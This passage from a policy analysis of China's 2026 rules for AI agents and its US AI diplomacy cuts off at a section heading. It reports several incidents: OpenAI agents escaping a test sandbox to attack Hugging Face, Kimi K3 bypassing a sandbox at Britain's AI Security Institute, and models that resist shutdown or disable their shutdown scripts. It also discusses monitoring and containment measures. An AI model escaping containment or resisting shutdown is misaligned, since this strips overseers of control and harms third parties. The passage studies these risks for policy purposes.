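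Advisory posts are another recorded route into official documents. Xue Lan chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 Ethical Norms, and Zeng Yi sits on it. Members of Zeng's Beijing institute also worked with staff of the World Internet Conference, a state-backed annual event, on its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The writing group included people from the Cyber Security Association of China and Lenovo. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described the report as a framework for managing frontier risk through the United Nations, but the report is an expert document and binds no ministry.

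Officials sometimes repeat an institute's ideas and credit the source. In his 2025 speech, Huo Fupeng of the planning commission cited Zhou's "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Institute researchers also write commentaries on existing official texts. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote one on TC260's Framework that appeared on the CAC's website.

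Legal scholars have also drafted wording for a possible general AI law. In 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed that developers monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law called for rules on accountability and emergency response for extreme risks. Legislators have adopted neither proposal.

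### Plausible guesses

The Third Plenum decision was a closer source for Xi's speech at the April 2025 Politburo study session than the people behind CnAISDA, whose influence Singer and colleagues thought the speech might reflect.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured at that session in April, said at WAIC in July that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, according to Concordia AI. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the WAIC speech does not prove that he did.

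The Shanghai laboratory's method may have influenced TC260's scheme for grading risks, which appeared two months later. Both use the setting and the model's abilities as criteria, but any engineer grading AI risks might choose those, and TC260 had probably begun drafting before the laboratory published.

A later white paper may also echo Yu Xiaohui's warning about weapons. It appears to be the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI offered a simpler explanation, that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had led at the international body overseeing the ban on chemical weapons. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

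## The 2026 rules for AI agents

Neither TC260's Framework nor the institutes' tests require companies to guard against loss of control. Regulators moved closer to such a requirement in 2026, when they issued guidelines for AI agents in May and ordered a mandatory national standard for them in June. Companies will have to meet the standard once it takes effect, but it deals with agents that the public uses, not with whether a new model could escape from its developer's laboratory.

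### Why regulators turned to agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry published their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that phone assistants, agents built into devices and cloud-based agents were spreading quickly, and that their autonomy and wide permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控).

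The official presented the guidelines as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" opinions, which aim for more than 70 percent adoption of intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. That target gives officials a reason to worry about everyday failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, regardless of their views on more distant dangers.

Agents had also become a matter of industrial security. Just over two weeks before the guidelines came out, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. AI Spectrum India's *China expands AI governance framework to address agent security challenges* reported that Chinese cybersecurity agencies also warned of fake add-ons for the agent OpenClaw that carried Trojan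 malware.

### What the guidelines ask for

Item 8 of the guidelines lists "loss of operational control" among the risks of agents, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Reuters, in The Straits Times, translated the phrase as "operational loss of control". The guidelines do not define the term. They list it after data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities, and call for research on encryption, permission management, attack detection and control of behaviour. In this context, it most likely means that an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over while it is running. The phrase is broad enough to cover an agent that resists correction, but an engineer could follow item 8 without considering that case.

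Reuters also reported that the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The Chinese text, which Sinocism published beside an English translation, is weaker. The four verbs (发现、干预、阻断、恢复) are in item 2, on improving the tools companies use to build agents. The sentence has no grammatical subject and calls for governance tools that would improve these four abilities, so it is more a goal for research and industry than a duty an inspector could check.

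The verbs describe a sensible sequence. If an agent starts copying a customer database, monitoring software detects it, someone pauses the agent, the system cuts off its access, and engineers repair the damage. The last step works only if people can still undo what the agent did.

Item 10 deals more directly with supervision. It calls for routine risk identification, early warning, and joint review by people and machines, with the ability to intercept an agent's actions. The abuses it names, such as automated attacks, privacy violations and online fraud, are committed by people using agents.

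Under item 6, developers should distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. Even for the last group, users keep the right to know and "the ultimate decision-making authority". Geopolitechs pointed out that this turns ordinary product features into regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may pay a bill, delete a file or approve a loan.

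Having the final say protects people less when they trust the agent too much. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a compliance guide for companies, gives the example of a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice. The manager believes its explanation and approves the transfer, so the money is lost even though a person made the final decision, as item 6 requires.

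### Penalties

The guidelines set no fines, since "opinions" cannot create penalties. Mondaq's guide likewise calls the guidelines a policy document.

Regulators have some leverage under item 11. In sensitive sectors, they decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the power to order a recall has to come from another law or standard. For entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves and report information. Item 14 adds voluntary credit ratings, through which industry bodies may discipline companies that abuse the technology or hide defects.

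Companies can still face penalties under other laws. The law firm Reed Smith listed rules on algorithms, data protection and cybersecurity among those that already apply to companies deploying agents. According to Mondaq, a company that gives an agent excessive permissions may face data-protection penalties, as well as contract and consumer claims. The guidelines could influence such cases by describing what a careful company does. New penalties specific to agents would need a firmer legal basis. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation.

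### The mandatory standard

Seven weeks after the guidelines, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) ordered a mandatory standard on agent safety in *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The standard's official English title is "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". It is first on a list of 29 planned standards, most of which cover familiar hazards, such as those from woodworking machines, farm equipment and electric wheelchairs.

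The CAC's parent office is responsible for the standard, and TC260 manages the work. The drafters are the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and CNCERT, the emergency centre that organised version 2.0 of the Framework. They have 18 months, the longest period on the list, so the text is due around the end of 2027. Before then they must collect comments and put the draft through a technical review. The agency also ordered an English translation, the only one in the notice, so it probably wants foreign regulators and companies to read the standard.

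The standard will cover agent products and services for the public, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article in the telecoms newspaper *Renmin Youdian Bao* (人民邮电报) that Xinhua republished. The newspaper named four problems that agents bring: information leaks, permissions that get out of control (权限失控), misuse of tools, and drift from the intended goal (意图偏离). Goal drift is closest to what AI safety researchers fear, although the term also covers ordinary errors, such as an assistant booking the wrong hotel.

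The newspaper expected the standard to turn broad red lines into requirements that testers can check, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervising agents, testing them and controlling their access to the market. Control over market access matters most, because regulators could keep an unsafe agent off the market before it does harm. The newspaper called the standard the first of its kind in the world, as did Brian Tse of Concordia AI, according to Outlook India.

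There are only hints of what the tests might look like. In July four China Mobile employees proposed a benchmark to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides agent security into four dimensions and 55 metrics, with tests that include simulated attacks. The benchmark is separate from the standard, but the agency named China Mobile first among the standard's drafters.

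TC260 has also been issuing voluntary guides for companies. One, dated 1 July, helps individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents in line with existing cybersecurity and data laws, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. A draft on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools followed at the end of the month. It recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). China also published seven standards on connecting agents in June, and the market regulator plans to make those on agents' identity codes mandatory "in due course" (适时), the Hong Kong news service etnet reported.

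Regulators have kept up the pace since September, when version 3.0 of the Framework added its appendix on agents. In October the technology site DoNews carried a report that the industry ministry had consulted on new standards for AI safety governance and for the interfaces agents use to reach tools and data. By early December the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission had issued an informatisation plan for 2026 to 2030, in which it promises better assessment and filing for agents.

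### Wang Lihong's warning

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, described a more serious danger than any in the May guidelines. According to Outlook India, Wang called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed software-testing environments), get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems.

The description fits the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Version 3.0 of the Framework, published two weeks after Wang spoke, described similar escapes.

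Chinese models have shown similar abilities. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Officials had good reason to see this as a domestic problem as well as an American one, although it is not clear whether Wang had Kimi K3 in mind.

The spread of commercial agents is the better explanation for the agent rules, and it is the one the CAC gave. These incidents cannot have prompted the rules, because the CAC issued the guidelines in May and the order for the mandatory standard came in June, both before the break-in.

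Wang's warning also bears on an argument that Geopolitechs attributed to many Chinese experts. They think stories of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or shut it down. This is a reasonable reply for an office assistant as long as the limits hold, but the July agents got past the limits their developer had set.

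### A refund agent and an escaped model

Suppose an online shop installs an agent to tell customers where their parcels are. For convenience, the shop's engineers connect it through an account that can also issue refunds. A customer complains, and the agent refunds an order without asking anyone. Mondaq uses a similar case to show how an agent can use only the tools it was given and still do something it should not.

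Now suppose the developer of the underlying model tests the next version with a hacking exercise in a sandbox that has no internet connection. The model finds a flaw in the sandbox, gets online and enters another company's servers to look for the answers.

| Requirement | Refund agent | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| User's final say (item 6) | The shop should have decided that refunds need approval | No customer or user is involved |
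| Rules and guardrails (item 7) | A built-in rule could reject refunds that nobody approved | The engineers had set limits, and the model got around them |
| Detect, intervene, block, recover (items 2 and 10) | Staff can spot the payment, stop the agent and reverse the refund | Would help, if monitoring noticed the escape in time |
| Filing, testing and recall (item 11) | Probably self-assessment for a shop; a bank could face stricter rules | No product is on the market to file or recall |
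| Mandatory standard, once finished | Probably applies, since the public uses the agent | Outside the scope described so far |

The May guidelines handle the shop's problem fairly well. The remedies are known, the damage is small and the shop can be held to account under ordinary law. The second case involves the frontier risks of autonomous cyberattack and loss of control. The most important measures there would be strong containment and a test for dangerous abilities before the exercise begins, but the guidelines include neither.

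Network intrusion law might make the developer liable after an intrusion. Legal scholars were still working out who should owe which duties. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a commentary in the *Legal Daily*, Zhao Jingwu argued that attacks by out-of-control agents create an imbalance between attack and defence. An agent can scan for weaknesses, guess passwords and write phishing emails continuously, while defenders still depend on human labour.

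### What developers have to test before release

Chinese developers must already meet CAC standards before releasing a model, and these mostly concern content. An examiner can check for banned content by asking the model questions and reading its answers. Testing for frontier risks is harder, because specialists may have to give the model tools and a simulated network and try to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

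The published rules do not appear to require any developer in China to test a model for frontier risks before releasing it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT test for some of these risks, but on their own initiative or with companies that volunteer. The ethics reviews that became official in April 2026 come closest to an obligation because their draft criteria included controllability, but that criterion did not require reviewers to check whether a model was deceptive or could help with weapons. The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards also allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, which leaves the choice to the developer.

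The concern with content has carried over to agents. In June, Xinhua's website and CAICT released a voluntary guide that grades the security of assistant agents on five levels. It recommends minimal permissions, sandboxes and human review of dangerous operations. For agents in government offices, it adds a check on ideology. It also recommends that developers build authoritative sources into their agents and suggests Xinhua's own news archive as one, so the agency stands to gain from the advice.

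The CAC can delay product releases. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the agency finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products once they took effect in August, according to Outlook India. The informatisation plan now extends filing and assessment to agents, to models that run on personal devices, and to services that imitate human companions. Regulators could add a test for dangerous abilities to that process, but Zhao did not mention one when describing the plan.

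## Beijing's response to American calls to slow AI in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful AI models. Xi Jinping was to begin a state visit to the United States eleven days later. Chinese official documents had warned for two years of loss of control, the danger Amodei's proposal was meant to address. Chinese officials and state media rejected the proposal, but the foreign ministry did not deny the danger.

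### What Amodei asked for

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require a slowdown, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). Chinese media reported some of these statements, but officials in Beijing did not comment.

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", drew replies within a day because of what he wrote about China. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Altman and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown.

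Amodei acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would still need China's cooperation, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. Beijing could therefore read the plan as a request to fall further behind before negotiating.

### The replies, 13 to 16 September

The table draws on reports by Channel NewsAsia and PTI and on an article in the state newspaper Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

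| Date | Speaker | On the American proposal | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | A "Cold War playbook" against China | Excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control" |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Not mentioned | Political subversion, cyberattacks and four other risks |
| 14 September | China Daily editorial | A "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance | A safety framework without China "is not quite global" |
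| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | "Fearmongering" disrupts global governance | AI bears on the well-being of all humanity |
| 15 September | Guo Jiakun | No country or company can solve the problem alone | Safeguards must keep AI from "getting out of control" |
| 16 September | Experts in Global Times | A way to make competitors slow down | Talk of runaway AI is a cover for business interests |

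The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, and China Daily, which writes for foreign readers, are state outlets but do not make policy. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the papers' editorial writers thought Washington planned to hold Chinese companies back and then use its lead to write the world's safety rules. The writers also accused American companies of using China as an excuse for export controls, runaway spending and regulation that would keep out smaller American competitors.

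A Global Times editorial used the fear of loss of control to argue against the export controls, saying that shutting China out of global innovation would raise the cost of trial and error for everyone. The argument has some merit, since countries that do not share what they learn from accidents may repeat one another's. But the editorial used the risk to support a demand that Beijing already had.

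Guo was answering different questions in his two statements, although they look contradictory. On 14 September, asked about Amodei's essay, he replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He was condemning a way of talking about AI without claiming that the danger was imaginary. The next day, asked about AI experts' warnings that the technology could kill humanity, he called for safeguards to be strengthened promptly and said that China took both the inherent and the secondary risks of AI seriously.

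On 15 September Guo tied the safeguards to the "incredible speed" of AI development, so his wording has the same ambiguity as Xi's call in July to "forestall loss of control". He cited version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, released the day before, as evidence of China's efforts. That version does describe models that resist shutdown.

### Chen Yixin's article

Chen's article came out the day after Amodei's essay, but it was probably not a reply. The minister published it on the social media account of *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. Bloomberg reported no sign that the timing was coordinated and noted that Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown (*China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, The Business Times). The Hong Kong service etnet reported that the article also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. If the issues are monthly, Chen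 had finished writing well before Amodei published.

Chen opened by summarising Xi's views on AI, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen also called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers.

Political security is the first of Chen's six risks. He warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. According to the Chinese text, carried by the financial site JRJ, China had more than 500 million AI users by June 2026.

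Chen's second risk was cyberattack. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and treated them as signs of a new phase in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale, attack and defence run automatically, and AI fights AI. Martin noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

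Chen also discussed AI agents as a way for secrets to leak. He warned that outsiders could remotely take over the device permissions of open-source agents such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw. This risk involves people hijacking agents rather than agents escaping human control. AFP, in a report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, noted that he did not address existential risk or any need to slow development.

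According to a summary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, his proposals include a platform for supervising AI safety, regular guidance for companies and government departments, and more research on chips and basic software. The chip and software research would speed up Chinese AI. He also complained, as Xi had in July, that certain countries invoke national security to restrict other countries' access to technology.

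The article told officials and companies to treat AI as a field of conflict with foreign powers.

### How Beijing could reject the plan and accept the risk

Amodei had combined a claim about danger with a remedy and a set of terms, and Chinese writers mostly attacked the terms. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official replies touched only lightly on slowing development and concentrated on how Amodei and others talked about China. They thought this was predictable because the Party always answers an attack on itself before a policy proposal that comes with it.

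A slowdown was also unattractive to a country that was catching up. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the *Guardian* that Beijing saw AI as a core capability of national sovereignty and the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American advantage. The Greek news site Enikos carried his remarks. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua said in the *Global Times* that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

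Beijing may also have seen less urgency. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Chan argued that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect rapid AI self-improvement soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. If so, policymakers would have little reason to slow down. Chan's account fits Chen's ranking of risks well, but it fits less well with the view of TC260's experts, who wrote in the same week that models were already showing signs of improving themselves.

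Beijing gave up almost nothing by affirming the danger. Guo promised no new limits on Chinese developers. He listed work already under way on laws, policies, ethics and rules, and cited the risk to argue for giving the United Nations the main role. The statement also made China look more responsible than Washington, where Trump had dismissed the warnings as a "global warming scam" the day before.

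Guo rejected Amodei's proposal but accepted its premise that AI could run out of control, which Xi had endorsed in July. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by the Global Times, called the talk of runaway AI a story that investors used to protect their interests. It would have been easier for the foreign ministry to take the same line and dismiss both the proposal and its premise.

### Chinese experts on slowing down

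Outside the state media, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism rather than rejection, much like the reaction in the United States. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told the two researchers that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang did not claim that the wider community supported pacing. They did not name the people they spoke to, so others cannot check how influential those people are.

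Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the *Guardian* that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. His colleague Brian Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks and differed on "how risks are framed and prioritised". Tse's description fits the scientists who sign joint statements, but Chen's article shows how much the framing matters. Chen and Amodei both worried about models that find software flaws, but Chen's answer was to make China less dependent on American technology.

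Beijing and Anthropic also disagree about who should monitor AI developers. Anthropic had proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this and relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing.

Zhang Hongjiang, the former BAAI chairman who signed the first IDAIS statement, gave the most direct argument for cooperation. He spoke in Singapore on 24 September, while Xi was in the United States. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he called the July break-in at Hugging Face "quite shocking" because the agents had gone beyond limits people had set, without any malicious intent. He did not expect any country or company to restrain itself in a race, so he wanted governments to build a mechanism that put safety above competition. More than 20 countries and regions had recently issued a joint statement on AI safety, but neither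 the United States nor China had joined.

### "AI safety in parallel"

After Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China decided to set up a governmental dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (23 July 2026), Sheehan proposed a modest purpose for the dialogue, which he called "AI safety in parallel".

Sheehan assumed that binding agreements were probably out of reach. Each country would keep competing and would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Contact between them would help both make their own systems safer, which matters because an AI accident can cross borders. It would also let each side see what the other was doing, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none and race harder.

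Sheehan thought the most valuable exchange would be about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. Testing methods can sometimes help developers build the abilities they detect, so he proposed weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He thought a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Where the technical details were too sensitive, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also thought Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, though not from its controls on speech.

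The dialogue does not require the Americans to trust a Chinese official who says his government takes a risk "very seriously", because a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan set one firm condition, that China must not use the dialogue to offer more safety in return for fewer chip controls. If that was all Chinese officials wanted, he wrote, the Americans should walk away.

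ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises the critics' case that Beijing has a history of using talks as cover and would use these to complain about export controls. Diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva, which achieved little. Sheehan's plan partly answers the worry about cheating because it requires no promises that would need verifying. For the same reason, it could not stop either country from building something dangerous, and Sheehan conceded that it might prove insufficient.

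### One dialogue, two descriptions

On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade teams had met in the United States just before Xi's visit and also discussed tariffs. This setting favoured the critics because trade talks are a natural place to raise chips, though the spokesperson did not mention chips.

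At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the leaders endorsed the talks and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments then described the result differently.

| | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | Guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | Exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
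| Topics | Testing models before release; keeping human judgement in command | Not specified |
| Incidents | A direct channel to warn of serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The American wording comes from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and from a November speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which also announced that the next round would be in November.

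The American term, "superintelligence", sounds more alarming because researchers use it for a system far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Trump and his officials apply it to AI in general, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". The Chinese reference to benefits is better evidence of a real difference between the two governments, since it leaves room for Beijing's usual demands about access and development.

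The incident channel is the most practical result but also the least defined. Zhang Hongjiang supported it because it could prevent misjudgements in an emergency, but he said nobody yet knew how serious an incident had to be before one country told another. That summer, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox at a British institute. Either Washington or Beijing could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report to the other.

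### Shenzhen in November

Bessent raised expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sheehan had proposed something similar. Bessent also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

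Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing protested against the chip controls through one ministry but left them out of its account of the leaders' meeting, which counts somewhat against the view that it wants to talk about AI only to get chips. It could still have raised the controls in private.

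Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together on AI to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua. He had made the same point to foreign audiences since 2023. Bessent gave a more specific account to CNBC the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

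The 2026 military agreement is broader than the commitment Xi made with Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is weaker, however, because it comes from an American official's interview, while the 2024 wording appeared in both governments' accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not describe any of them.

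The publicly reported results in Shenzhen were statements of principle. Bessent and Xinhua described no shared test, exchange of results or threshold for using the incident channel. On the same day Trump told the summit, with Xi in the chair, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. In September the leading American companies had asked for restraint and Beijing had refused their terms. By November Trump was rejecting international rules, while Xi was asking for cooperation on human control.

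## Whether the language reflects conviction or diplomatic positioning

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi asked Trump to help keep AI under human control, but neither government announced a new limit on its own developers. Some analysts take statements like this as a sign that Chinese leaders have begun to fear AI could escape control, and others think Beijing raises the subject to gain influence. The documents partly support both views. Technical experts have described the danger in growing detail for Chinese readers, while diplomats have raised it mainly in arguments about who writes the rules.

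### What the analysts argue

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think Chinese concern about extreme risk is growing but mixed. In 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the fear of catastrophic AI, though he thought it had still been unclear in 2023 whether Xi's Initiative and China's signature at Bletchley came from "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". A year later, he and Singer judged documents by their audience, treating texts for foreigners as primarily diplomatic and texts for Chinese ministries and companies as more likely to show what Chinese policymakers think. They placed version 2.0 of TC260's Framework in the domestic group, but added that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

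*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and his CnAISDA co-authors published in AI Frontiers, is blunter. It says that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed in Seoul, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek signed the 2024 domestic pledges but was missing from the 2025 round.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks this camp sees more agreement than exists. In July 2025 he responded to Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville looked at the rules Chinese companies must follow, including a CAC standard that requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. A sample set, which one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.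 When the China Media Project asked three approved chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and described the government's own efforts instead.

This is strong evidence of what China enforces, but weaker evidence of what TC260's experts mean when they write about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, a problem that has little to do with political content. In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville argued that foreigners should "expect China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. His best example was open-source AI. Chinese companies and industry associations knew that criminals could misuse downloadable models, but Xi still promised the world more open-source cooperation.

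MIRI takes the most hopeful view. Seven of the twelve entries in the July 2026 edition of its memo quote Chinese officials or texts that Beijing issued or signed, all for international audiences. The other five cover CnAISDA and Chinese scholars, including Zeng Yi's remark to a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. The memo omits the most important domestic texts, the Third Plenum clause and TC260's Framework. Statements to foreigners are reasonable evidence that Beijing will negotiate, which is what MIRI wanted to show. They don't establish conviction, because a government that only wanted a say in the negotiations would be just as willing to talk.

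Several writers see self-interest behind Beijing's AI diplomacy. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, argues that Beijing's efforts to shape AI norms are largely self-serving and aimed at catching up and exporting illiberal values. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who said China wants access to foreign models, chips and research because "that is what it needs at this stage". Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, traced a shift from exporting Chinese infrastructure to rewriting global norms. Wong, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, added a commercial motive, since the spread of Chinese standards makes it easier for Chinese companies to sell their models abroad.

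Michael Varga, who sells security software, noted in HSToday's *Beijing's Campaign to Define the AI Age* that in July 2026 Xi first called for human control and then attacked the "overstretching" of national security. Varga thinks Beijing accepts that the risks are real and is trying to define which controls count as responsible and which as protectionism.

Chinese writers disagree as well. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, compared an extreme AI accident to Chernobyl. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) wanted planners to treat AI's escape from human control as a certainty instead of a small probability. He proposed physical cut-off devices, lifetime liability for developers, and a worldwide freeze on similar systems when any region detects an extreme danger. He wrote in Chinese for a policy journal,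 with state research funding, so he had little reason to impress foreigners. A student's article does not represent the Party's position, but it shows that someone at the Party's own academy can publish this argument.

The editors' questions in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a Fudan University journal in Shanghai, include how developing countries can gain "agenda-setting power". Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers Americans discuss. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

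Officials may also accept the danger but trust the state to contain it. The journalist Lily Kuo wrote in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the lack of public criticism to political control, so this silence does not show that Chinese people agree with the official position.

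### Studies of the texts

Numbers could help to settle the dispute, but three studies that compared Chinese and foreign material had other aims. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) began with a search for the Chinese term for general AI and used the results to find more keywords, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). It gave priority to senior scientists, company experts and officials, and focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to AI safety and security. It describes the search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. This method can show that such statements exist, but not whether believers outnumber sceptics.

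*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares the risk categories in government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with those in company policies. The government texts range from binding laws to statements by the executive, so a risk can appear in the comparison even if no one is required to act on it.

The third study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), looked for subjects that documents from both countries cover. It found that Chinese documents mention biological and chemical risks, but less than American ones do. It also noted that TC260 had dropped AI-made chemical and biological weapons from its standard for generative AI.

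TC260 uses the word *shikong* so broadly that counting it would not show whether the language reflects conviction or diplomatic positioning. A useful count would record who loses control of what, whether the drafters proposed a remedy, and whether the text is binding.

Only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

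### Four explanations

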